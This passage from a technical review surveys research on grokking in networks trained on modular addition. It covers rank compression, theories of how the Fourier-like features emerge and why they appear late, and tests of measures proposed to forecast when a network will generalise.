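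Mehendale and Chopra first looked at the order of events in 30 transformers learning addition modulo 97. All memorised the training pairs early, and 29 later reached 95% test accuracy, which the paper calls the onset of grokking. Onset came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix leading into the neurons fell most steeply about 900 steps after onset, whether onset was early or late. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, this rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15% to 23% in networks that only memorised.

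However, whether the fall comes after the onset depends on the choice of 95% as the threshold. The fall typically began about 1,900 steps earlier, when test accuracy averaged 34%. Mehendale and Chopra also counted the directions they had to keep to avoid changing the network's outputs by more than 10%. For most of the matrices, this count had completed half its fall some 700 to 1,000 steps before the onset. Compression therefore overlaps with the rise in accuracy, so timing alone can't show which causes the other.

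So they limited the rank from the start of training. They wrote a weight matrix as the product of two narrower ones, which can't have a higher rank than the width they share. Splitting a matrix in this way affects training even without a limit, so the right comparison is with a split matrix that still has full rank. These are the numbers of networks that grokked within 25,000 steps:

| Highest rank allowed | Limit on the embedding | Limit on the matrix into the neurons |
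|---|---|---|
| No limit (split matrix) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Limiting the embedding stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking, although the solution that unrestricted networks find needs only about eight of its directions. Limiting the other matrix to rank 32 barely changed the average onset of grokking, from 14,100 steps to 14,350. Lower limits delayed grokking or made it less reliable.

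Some of the failures may only be delays. Networks with a split embedding and no rank limit already needed about 18,000 steps on average, which leaves little time before the cut-off at 25,000. Oddly, a limit of 24 on the embedding did better than a limit of 32, and five networks per setting are too few to explain why. But if low rank drove grokking, imposing it early should have helped, and there is no clear sign that it did.

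The apparent effect of limiting the first matrix's rank depends on which network is used for comparison. In networks with one hidden layer and squared error, splitting the first matrix without limiting its rank reduced the onset of grokking from about 12,500 steps to 1,700. Limiting the rank to 32 raised it to 4,100. The low-rank network therefore seems to grok three times faster than the ordinary network, but it is more than twice as slow as the split network of full rank.

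The rank limits don't rule out that losing directions at the right moment helps, for instance because the lost directions held memorised answers. The ordinary squared-error networks are better evidence on this point. When they reached 95% test accuracy, the effective rank of their first matrix was still about 116 out of a possible 128, close to its highest value, and nearly all of its 10% fall came afterwards. Compression therefore can't have caused grokking in those networks. In the transformers, compression is a reliable sign that grokking is under way, but nobody has shown that it is a cause.

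## Theories of how training finds the circular features

A network can use waves to solve modular addition, but gradient descent only lowers the loss on the training pairs, and a lookup table for those pairs would lower it just as well. The margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues describes the best network under a particular penalty, but it doesn't explain how training gets there from random weights or why it takes so long. Several theories address these questions by describing how the weights change during training.

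### Competition between frequencies

He et al., who described the finished network as a majority vote, also worked out how each neuron comes to have a single frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain waves of every frequency. If all the weights are very small, the logits are close to zero and every answer gets a probability of about 1/p, so training raises the right answer's logit relative to the average. In a network of squared neurons trained on all p² pairs, neurons don't affect one another at this stage, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron.

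For one frequency in one neuron, let r be the size of the wave in the input weights and q its size in the output weights. The misalignment D is the angle between the output phase and twice the input phase, which coincide in a finished network. With a suitable unit of time, the three quantities change as follows:

dr/dt = 2rq cos D

dq/dt = r² cos D

dD/dt = −(4q + r²/q) sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its own formula linking alignment to growth requires a plus.) The misalignment always moves towards zero. Both waves grow while the misalignment is less than a quarter turn and shrink while it is more. They also grow faster as they get larger.

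Suppose a neuron contains two frequencies whose waves all start at size 1, with misalignments of 30 and 90 degrees. Solving the equations gives these sizes for the output waves:

| Frequency starting at 30° | Frequency starting at 90° | Misalignments by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30° and 90° |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2° and 12° |
| 10 | 3.0 | below 1° and 1° |
| 100 | 4.1 | both below 1° |

The frequency that starts at 90 degrees has to turn before it can grow, so it stays behind the other. In these equations, its waves would become infinite after 0.75 units of time, compared with 0.64 for the other frequency, though real weights would leave the range in which the equations hold before then. This time is inversely proportional to the waves' starting size, so the slower frequency could catch up only if its waves started nearly a fifth larger.

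He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate the neuron. The proof assumes neurons with squared activations, tiny starting weights and training on all input pairs. In practice, these neurons train badly because a few that happen to be well aligned outgrow the rest. ReLU neurons train well but keep to one frequency only approximately. Part of each update goes into multiples of the main frequency, in amounts that shrink roughly as the inverse square of the multiple.

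### Memorising, then pruning

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2. They observed three stages but did not derive them from the equations.

During memorisation, which ended around step 2,200, the network fitted all its training pairs and got about 70% of the test pairs right. The network applies the same weights to both inputs, so it gives (3, 5) and (5, 3) the same answer. The test pairs it got right were all mirror images of training pairs, so this was not real generalisation, and it failed on all the others. It first fitted the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero, and only then fitted those. By the end of this stage most neurons had a leading frequency, with noise at the other frequencies.

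In the next stage, up to about step 10,000, the weights kept growing because larger logits still lowered the loss, while weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies in each neuron. The test loss dropped sharply. After that, the training loss was almost zero, so weight decay dominated and the weights shrank. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the weights were already shrinking during the plateau, whereas in the network modulo 23, most of the drop came while the weights were still growing. That network trained on a much larger share of the pairs, and only about three in ten test pairs were effectively new to it. Pruning may have occurred in both runs, but the weight norm fell before the jump only in the main run.

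### Fitting with fixed features

Another group of theories explains the delay by a change in how the network learns. For weights w close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output for x. While the linear approximation around w₀ holds, training amounts to fitting a linear model with these gradients as fixed features, which researchers call lazy training. In rich training, the features change. The dot product of the gradients for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, which determines how much learning one example affects the output for the other.

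Fixed features are poorly suited to modular addition. The numbers enter the network as arbitrary symbols, so the kernel for two pairs, averaged over random starting weights, depends only on which numbers the pairs share. The pairs (3, 5) and (2, 6) both sum to 1 modulo 7 but share no numbers, so learning the answer for the first doesn't particularly help with the second.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a network groks when it starts training in the lazy regime, its initial features fit the task poorly, and the training set is large enough to generalise from, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

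Their mathematical analysis covers a simpler task, in which the target is the square of one weighted sum of n input coordinates. A method with fixed features needs on the order of n² examples to learn it, but a network that adapts its features needs only on the order of n. With a number of examples between these two, a lazy network can fit the examples early and generalise much later. They split the test loss exactly into three terms and found that the term for badly aligned features falls late in training.

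Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness directly by multiplying the network's output by a factor α. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training set, so the features hardly change. Lowering α made the delay in generalization disappear in a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues also trained a small network on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose.

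In their view, large starting weights delay generalisation because they make a network lazy, not because a particular norm is good or bad. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights had nearly the same effect as raising α fourfold. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a symptom of poor initialisation that can be avoided with larger targets or smaller starting weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) accepts the lazy-to-rich description but calls the causal role of the weight norm unclear. Truong and colleagues later held the norm at different values and showed that it can determine how soon a network generalises. This result fits the lazy account if a higher norm keeps the features from changing.

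### A formula for the delay

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for how long a network stays lazy when its starting weights are scaled up by a large factor α and its weight decay λ is small. Kumar and colleagues gave no such formula.

Their argument applies to networks in which multiplying all weights by s multiplies the output by a fixed power of s. With large weights, a slight change in the direction of the weight vector is enough to fit the training set, so the network behaves lazily. Weight decay then shrinks the vector to about αe^(−λt) times its reference size while its direction hardly changes. The lazy period ends when this factor is close to 1, which happens at

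t = (ln α)/λ.

Doubling the weight decay halves the delay, and raising α from 10 to 100 doubles it. Liu and colleagues obtained a formula of the same form by assuming that a network generalises at a certain norm, but this one does not need that assumption.

Lyu and colleagues proved that as α grows, the change takes up a smaller and smaller fraction of the delay before it. For large α, the predictions still match those of the best classifier with fixed features at 99% of the delay. By 101%, the weights have come close to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, which are necessary but not sufficient. The proof assumes smooth neurons, infinitely small training steps and an initial output of zero.

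The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, and the team relied on an experiment for modular addition. They trained a ReLU network on 40% of the input pairs for addition modulo 97. The network fitted the training pairs within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after roughly ten million. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump, as the formula predicts.

Leaving the lazy period doesn't guarantee generalisation. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task that suits the fixed features better than the learned ones. The network's test accuracy reached 100% early, then fell to nearly 50% with further training, an effect they called misgrokking. The late solution is better only for some tasks, so the argument for modular addition also needs a reason to expect the network to learn waves. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues gives one, but it uses a different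 norm to measure the size of the weights, so the two results don't combine into a proof.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also splits training into a fast and a slow part. The network first converges to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one through weights that all fit the training set.

### Why lazy networks fail at modular addition

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that methods with fixed features need a constant fraction of all p² pairs to learn modular addition, however large p is. With less data, these methods have an expected squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero.

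The proof starts from the fact that a method that treats all symbols alike learns the true addition table exactly as well as a table with its rows, columns and answers shuffled. There are too many shuffled tables for a small set of fixed features to work for all of them. Ordinary training also treats the symbols alike, but it can adapt its features to the table being learned.

The team also proved that a moderately wide network can fit the training pairs perfectly with fixed features, so early overfitting is possible. For the later period, they considered networks of squared neurons that fit all training pairs with a nearly maximal margin relative to their largest weight. These networks generalise from on the order of p^(5/3) pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is a share of the table that shrinks towards zero as p grows. The team measured the weights' size by the largest one because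 earlier work had linked AdamW to solutions in which this weight is small.

In their experiments, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and eventually closed it, but also slowed training.

The lower bound is for squared error, which can be large even when a network gives the right answer the highest score, so the bound doesn't show that the network answers incorrectly. Mohamadi and colleagues note that no one has proved a similar bound for the share of wrong answers. The theory also doesn't specify the constant fraction, so we can't use it to tell whether the 30% of pairs that Nanda and colleagues used is below that fraction.

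Shuffling also casts doubt on a competing theory. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that weight decay only makes the embedding uniform, with small distances between successive numbers, and that this isn't enough for grokking. They say the training pairs must also lie close enough to the test pairs in the addition table, and that the distribution of training pairs limits test accuracy. But multiplying every number by the same constant leaves the task unchanged and moves neighbouring pairs far apart, so nothing in the task favours the usual order. Simply shrinking the weights would also bring the embeddings of successive numbers closer together.

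### From leftover error to waves

The lazy account explains why the early solution fails but not how the features change afterwards. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) tracked the training signal that reaches the neurons in a two-layer network with squared-error loss.

In Tian's first, lazy stage, the output weights fit the training set using the neurons' random responses, while the neurons' own weights hardly change. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect. The remaining error is related to the correct answers and gives the neurons a weak but useful gradient. The size of this gradient is proportional to the weight decay, which therefore acts as a learning rate for the features.

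In the second stage, each neuron learns independently and increases an "energy". This energy is half the sum of the squared totals, where each total adds up the neuron's activity, minus its average over all training pairs, for the pairs with the same right answer. The energy is high if the neuron responds similarly to pairs with the same answer and differently to pairs with different answers. It is closely related to the share that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tracked while training loss was flat. Tian proved that for squared neurons, an odd modulus and a complete table, every local maximum of this energy is a single frequency. All the maxima are equally high, so the frequency a neuron reaches depends on where it starts.

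In the third stage, the neurons interact. Those with similar responses push each other apart, and once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy has maxima only at the frequencies it has not learned.

The waves remain maxima if the training set has on the order of p log p pairs. Tian's experiments with different moduli followed this trend, although the theorem doesn't give the constant. With too few or badly chosen pairs, a neuron can instead reach a maximum that memorises. This gives another explanation for ungrokking, which is that a smaller training set changes the maxima. Tian presents the theory as a foundation for the circuit-efficiency account of Varma and colleagues.

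Near the boundary, the learning rate can affect which solution training finds. With 20% of the pairs modulo 127, Adam found waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005, it found solutions that had higher energy but did not generalise.

The theory also suggests that starting the output weights at zero would shorten the delay, because the early signal to the neurons would then contain no random part from those weights. Tian found that this sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks with little data. In the main experiment, modulo 71, only networks with weight decay grokked. But Tian argues that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary, since a strong enough signal before the output weights settle can also start feature learning.

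### Deriving the waves from the training data

Before analysing training, He and colleagues write the weights as waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this assumes the connection between waves and addition. Their own analysis starts from statistics of the training examples, which they call probability signatures.

When the weights are small, the strongest part of the gradient depends on how often each answer occurs for a given a. In a complete addition table, every answer occurs once for each a, so these counts contain no useful information. The next strongest part depends on which values of b and the answer occur together for a given a. The answer is always b shifted by a, so these statistics form a matrix that shifts a list of p values by a places.

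All these shift tables have the same eigenvectors, which are lists that a shift only multiplies by a constant. For a shift of one place, such a list v must satisfy

v(y + 1) = ωv(y).

Shifting the list p times returns it to its original order, so ω^p = 1 and v(y) = ω^y. The real and imaginary parts of v are the cosine and sine waves of one frequency. In these coordinates, the leading equations split into separate equations for each frequency, and the fastest-growing frequency comes to dominate the neuron.

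The disagreement with He and colleagues is smaller than it sounds, because any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, so using waves as coordinates doesn't assume the result. The new derivation adds a way to find suitable coordinates for other tasks. For XOR, an operation that compares the binary digits of two numbers, it predicted a different set of patterns, and these appeared in the trained weights.

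Wang and colleagues also include weight decay in the growth equations. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and small waves grow slowly, so a neuron can't make up for a poor start by training longer. In the simplified equations, a neuron escapes decay only if the wave at some frequency would have become infinite before time 1/λ without weight decay. Weight decay thus determines both which neurons and which frequencies survive.

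The team tested this modulo 113, training on 80% of the pairs and replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned the whole training set, including the random answers, and got every test pair wrong. With weight decay of 0.0001, it still learned the random answers but also generalised. At 0.0005 it generalised without learning the random answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were close to a single frequency.

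A more direct test of the equations used only 50 neurons and all pairs modulo 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted it correctly for 93% of them, compared with about a third for guessing among the three possible frequencies. The equations apply only to smooth activation functions with curvature at zero. Tanh has no curvature there, which is consistent with the poor generalisation of tanh networks. The derivation does not cover ReLU, which works well but is not smooth at zero.

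### Comparison with the measured stages

The theories differ in how much they explain about the plateau that Nanda and colleagues measured:

| Theory | What the proofs cover | Progress before the jump | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | All pairs, squared neurons, tiny weights | Observed, not derived | Not predicted |
| Kumar and colleagues | A polynomial task | Features adapt after the fit | Grows with α, no formula |
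| Lyu and colleagues | Smooth networks, large starting weights | Little until close to the jump | (ln α)/λ |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Addition with part of the data, squared neurons | Kernel changes after the fit, in experiments | Not predicted |
| Tian | Mainly squared neurons, all pairs or a large enough sample | Neurons move towards waves | Shorter with more weight decay, no formula |
| Wang and colleagues | Small weights, smooth neurons, with an estimate of sampling error | Waves grow separately | Not predicted |

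The lazy-network theory gives the only explicit formula for the delay, but it fits the hidden progress least well. If the predictions stayed those of a lazy network until just before the jump, excluded loss should stay flat for most of the plateau. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, excluded loss rose for most of that time. This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes the limit of very large starting weights, but that limit seems to describe this transformer poorly. Tian's account allows the features to improve gradually while test accuracy is flat, but it doesn't predict when the jump comes because the analysis leaves out the time between stages.

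The theories also disagree about when the waves begin to form. In Tian's theory, the neurons are still nearly random when the network has fitted its training set, but He and colleagues already saw leading frequencies at that point. Nanda and colleagues' measurements are closer to Tian's theory, because their network's early fit didn't depend on the key frequencies. Differences in starting weights and in the amount of data could explain the disagreement.

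None of these proofs covers a transformer with learned attention, so they don't explain why some attention heads learn to multiply waves. They also don't explain why the transformers that researchers have analyzed use only a handful of frequencies. In Tian's third stage, missing frequencies attract the remaining neurons, so the network should eventually learn every frequency. That fits the one-layer networks that McCracken and colleagues trained without an embedding, but not the ones they trained with an embedding.

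## Measures that do not need the algorithm, and tests of their forecasts

Restricted and excluded loss depend on the key frequencies, which researchers know only after training. A developer who wants a warning needs a measure they can compute during training without knowing which solution the network will learn. Several researchers have proposed such measures since 2023.

Ideally, such a measure also needs no labelled examples from outside the training set. Anyone who has those examples can watch the loss on them, so a forecast based on them is useful only if it comes before that loss begins to fall. Most studies use an easier test, measuring lead time to the point where test accuracy reaches 90%, 95% or 98%. By then the improvement has often been visible for some time.

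### Oscillations, volume and curvature

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to predict early in training whether a network would generalise at all, so that they could stop unpromising runs and save computing time. They had noticed that the learning curves of networks that grok tend to oscillate, so they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and calculated the energy of the remaining signal (the sum of its squared values).

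They trained two-layer transformers on half of the pairs modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A map of the energy of the early oscillations for each combination looked similar to a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, but this comparison doesn't provide a threshold or an error rate. The settings could also explain both maps. Small learning rates and small weight decay gave the best generalisation, so the settings alone might predict the outcome as well as the oscillations do. Even a reliable version of the method would predict only whether a network generalises, not when.

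The local learning coefficient is based on how much freedom the weights have. Take all the weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

when ε gets smaller, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. In general, λ is half the number of weights if all of them matter, and lower if many changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected. According to singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that the coefficient comes from, solutions with a lower λ become more probable as the amount of data grows, provided that they fit equally well.

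Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated the coefficient while training 100 networks, each with 1,024 squared neurons, on addition modulo 53. The estimate uses only training examples. Averaged over the networks, it peaked before validation accuracy improved, then fell as accuracy rose. The sum of the loss's second derivatives, a simpler measure of curvature, peaked at about the same time. The two measures diverged only after the networks had generalised, when the coefficient kept falling while the curvature rose.

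This is not yet a forecast, because Cullen and colleagues don't define an alarm or give a lead time. An observer can recognise a peak only after the values have started to fall, and an average over 100 networks doesn't show how early the peak comes in each one. A fixed threshold would not work across networks either, because the final coefficient grows in proportion to both the modulus and the number of neurons.

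The team's formulas also don't predict the fall. They give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for a memorising network of this size with frozen input weights, and about 81,000 for a typical final network. The two values aren't comparable because the first covers only the output weights, so the measurements are the only evidence for the fall.

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, used a cheaper measure of curvature called the commutator defect. From the current weights, take a small gradient step on one batch of training examples, A, and then a step on another batch, B. Return to the starting point and take the steps in the opposite order. The defect is

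D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights reached in the two orders, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two batches at the starting point. If the gradients were the same at all nearby points, the order would make no difference and D would be zero.

Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial value. In two-layer transformers trained on half of the pairs modulo 97, it went off before generalisation in all 12 runs on four operations, including addition. The alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, and 1,117 steps before on average. Addition took about 2,900 steps in total.

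The defect also grew in networks that never generalised. On a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, it reached 30 to 50 times its starting value, well past the tenfold rise the alarm requires. In the successful runs it eventually reached at least 513 times its starting value, so the two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards. But Xu notes that the curves overlap early on, when a warning would be useful. A higher threshold would separate the groups better, but the alarm would come later.

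Part of the defect's early rise may reflect only memorisation. Its numerator is a distance roughly proportional to the curvature times the length of the gradients, and its denominator is proportional to the square of that length. The defect therefore rises when gradients shrink, even if the curvature stays the same, and gradients shrink once a network has fitted its training examples.

Xu also tested whether a larger defect causes generalisation, by repeatedly pushing the weights in the direction in which the two orders differ. None of these runs generalised noticeably earlier. Nanda and colleagues use a stricter definition of a progress measure, which requires a causal link. Under that definition, this result counts against the defect as a progress measure in modular arithmetic.

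### Long leads and uninformative alarms

Lead times are much longer at low learning rates. At the lowest rate Xu tried, the alarm came about 128,000 steps before generalisation, after 5% of the run. Xu found that the lead time grows as the time to generalise raised to the power 1.27. This fit uses 43 runs with a detectable alarm, although the sweep included 72 runs on operations that generalise.

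A long lead is not necessarily informative. If an alarm always came at the end of memorisation, it would have an enormous lead in slow runs without showing how slow they were going to be. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applied the same rule to two language-like tasks, and the results suggest that this is a real problem. One task, Dyck, is to track how deeply brackets are nested. Three networks trained on it at the same learning rate gave these results:

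| Alarm at step | 1,000 | 9,000 | 13,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation at step | 44,000 | 32,000 | 29,000 |

The networks generalised in the reverse order of their alarms, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern.

The fitted formulas don't solve this. In the other task, SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Xu's formula for the lead on this task is 0.149 t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network generalises. For the slowest network, which generalised at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training. Using the formula as a forecast would also require working back from the alarm to t, since t is what the forecast is meant to predict.

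In a related comparison, Xu reports no false positives among six control runs trained without weight decay, on the grounds that none of them generalised. But a false positive is an alarm in a run that doesn't generalise, so the controls' failure to generalise shows only that a false positive was possible in all six.

### Clusters in the representations

Other measures are based on how similarly a network treats examples with the same answer, so they require knowing the right answers but not the algorithm. As a network learns addition modulo 7, for example, its internal activity for (3, 5) and (2, 6) should become more similar.

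Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, turned it into a ratio of distances, calculated from the activity just before the output layer:

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own class centre).

Each possible answer is a class, and a class's centre is the average activity for the pairs with that answer. The ratio resembles the share that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tracked, which also compares pairs with the same sum. Golwala uses only pairs outside the training set, so memorising the training pairs can't raise the ratio directly.

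Golwala's alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight transformers that learned multiplication modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs, the alarm went off on average 950 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. The networks generalised between steps 4,200 and 5,900. An alarm based on a fall in the weight norm went off on average 450 steps too late.

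The lead depends strongly on the amount of data, as single runs with different training sets show:

| Share of pairs used for training | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation at step | 15,800 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Lead in steps | 3,400 | 500 | −500 | 0 |

Golwala explains the missing lead at 40% and 50% by saying that clusters and right answers form at nearly the same time. The alarm rule is also responsible, because it takes its baseline at step 3,000, when the network trained on 40% of the pairs generalised, so no warning was possible. The rule works only for someone who already knows that generalisation will come after step 3,000.

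In the other runs, accuracy was probably already rising during much of the lead time. In a separate test with five networks, Golwala recorded accuracy on unseen pairs 200 steps after the alarm. It was between 32% and 37% in three networks, 7% in the fourth and 99% in the fifth, compared with about 1% for guessing. Since the ratio requires labelled pairs outside the training set, the obvious comparison is with the loss on those same pairs. Golwala compared the ratio with the weight norm and a running average of the gradients, but not with this loss.

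An alarm also doesn't guarantee that generalisation will follow soon. When Golwala cut the weight decay to a tenth after the alarm, three networks took about 16,300 steps on average to generalise instead of 5,600. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented two of three networks from generalising within 20,000 steps. Golwala sees the experiment as evidence that the ratio tracks a condition for generalisation. But the experiment didn't include runs with the same changes at other times, so it doesn't show that the timing of the alarm mattered.

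Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network with one hidden layer on half of the pairs modulo 53. To measure how sensitive the network was to losing neurons, they tested copies saved during training 100 times each, with a random 30% of the neurons switched off each time. The variance in test accuracy across trials was negligible during memorisation, rose when generalisation began, and fell back almost to zero afterwards.

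The variance of accuracy across trials can't give much warning. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so if its average over the trials is m, its variance can't exceed m(1 − m). While accuracy is close to zero in every trial, the variance must be too, however much the network is changing internally.

The embeddings of the same kind of network changed slightly earlier. Salah and Yevick calculated how closely the vectors for each pair of numbers align and arranged the results in a grid. Faint diagonal stripes appeared around epoch 300, when the network had memorised its training pairs, and became clearer around epoch 450, as test accuracy began to rise. The stripes mean that the similarity of two numbers depends on their difference, as it does for points on circles. This measure needs no test examples, but the stripes are visible only if the numbers are in their usual order, and an observer might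 not know that the order matters.

### Restricted and excluded loss on a parity task

If general measures give little or unreliable warning, measures based on the correct rule might do better. Lin and Wang tested this on their parity task, in which the network decides whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd. The correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid. They computed restricted loss from only the checkerboard part of the network's output and the output's average, and excluded loss from the output with the checkerboard part removed.

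Neither restricted loss nor excluded loss was a useful early predictor of generalisation in the four runs examined. Restricted loss fell only just before the test loss, and excluded loss rose only around the time of generalisation. Two measures based on the work of Barak and colleagues did no better. The distance the weights had moved from their starting values levelled off early in training, and the checkerboard appeared in the last hidden layer only when the test loss fell.

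All four runs had a long plateau followed by a steep rise, so there may have been fewer early signs than in a gradual improvement. The checkerboard also describes the right answers, not how the network computes them. The key frequencies in modular addition are more specific because they identify which of many possible solutions a network uses. The parity result therefore shows that knowing the rule isn't enough for an early warning, but not whether knowing the network's internal method would have helped.

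Something in these networks changed about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, when the effect of the brief changes in weight decay described earlier became orderly. But this effect can't be used to forecast when a network will generalise, because measuring it requires training altered copies of the network until they generalise. Lin and Wang trained 3,310 copies for one example run.

### What a fair forecast needs

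In most of these studies, a measure counts as an early warning if it changes before test accuracy does. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) argues for a much stricter test, modelled on how weather forecasts are judged.

The event to be forecast has to be defined in advance as an absolute level, such as 95% test accuracy. Howe twice defined it as a fraction of the best score in the run, and both times a single unusual value distorted the result. The forecaster can use only data from the run so far and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. An alarm after the event gets no credit, and a run that reaches the event without an alarm counts as a miss.

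Lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of unsuccessful runs that trigger an alarm. A rule that raises the alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time and never misses a successful run. Howe allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

The choice of unsuccessful runs also matters, because some networks only need more time, and an alarm in such a run may be correct. A better test uses networks that can't succeed, for example because the training data lacks something essential. The hardest cases are networks that develop many of the expected features but still fail.

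Finally, the researcher must set the alarm's threshold on one set of runs and score the alarm on another, preferably on runs made after the threshold is chosen. Howe also requires at least five unsuccessful runs in each set, which is a low minimum. A rule that raises no false alarms in five runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm.

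The defect and ILDR both have alarm rules and lead times, but neither has a false-alarm rate of this kind. The other measures have no fixed alarm rule.

### Forecasts for 466 grokking runs

Howe applied these standards to 466 existing training runs of transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, an intervention held the weight norm at a chosen value or encouraged a particular structure in the network's representations. These interventions changed the time to generalise by a factor of up to about 100.

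The best results are for handwritten digits, where a forecaster that combined several measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on runs that Howe set aside for testing. This was 60% of the delay between memorisation and generalisation, and the forecaster gave no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, for which Howe registered predictions in advance, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

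These results did not hold when the networks were trained differently. Howe set the alarms using ordinary runs and then tested them on runs with interventions. The median lead of the weight norm fell to zero because the interventions held the norm at values where ordinary networks never generalise, yet these networks did. (Truong and colleagues also found that networks can generalise over a wide range of norms.) The combined forecaster also failed, because it used the norm to rule out false alarms and the norm was no longer related to generalisation as it had been in ordinary runs.

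A simpler measure, based only on the content of the network's representations, gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps in the runs with interventions, but it tends to give false alarms when the unsuccessful networks resemble successful ones. Howe got the best compromise by accepting its alarms only when the weight norm was in a range that earlier experiments had shown to be workable. This gave a median lead of 12,400 steps and missed no runs. The range came from knowledge of what affects generalisation, not from fitting a threshold to the new data. Thresholds fitted on digits didn't work for arithmetic, and those fitted on arithmetic didn't work for digits.

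On the arithmetic runs, no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms. These runs included networks that had formed the expected structure but were blocked from generalising. The blocked networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before generalising, so any alarm sensitive enough to detect the successful ones also went off for the blocked ones. The lead of 10,400 steps is therefore no evidence that anyone can forecast grokking in modular addition.

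A measure that needed no labels, based on the spectrum of the network's activity, appeared to give the best early warning in the first set of test runs, with a lead of 34,200 steps. In a further test with new runs, it raised false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe examined individual runs and found that the measure was mostly detecting whether a run had been through an intervention.

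Howe worked alone and registered the predictions in a public code repository, not with an independent body. Howe reports failures, which makes selective reporting less likely, but other researchers would need to repeat the tests on their own runs.

### An attention head that forms first

The language-model half of Howe's study concerns the ability to continue repeated text, a skill whose mechanism is partly known. An attention head called an induction head helps with this. If the sequence "A B" has appeared before and the model now reads "A", the induction head finds the earlier "A" and copies the "B" that followed it. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which attends to the previous symbol. Howe used this earlier-layer head as a sign that the induction head was about to form.

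In 30 small transformers trained on an artificial language, the ability to copy appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The earlier head reached its threshold a median of 975 steps before copying appeared. The order in which the networks reached this threshold almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy. A threshold on the training loss matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

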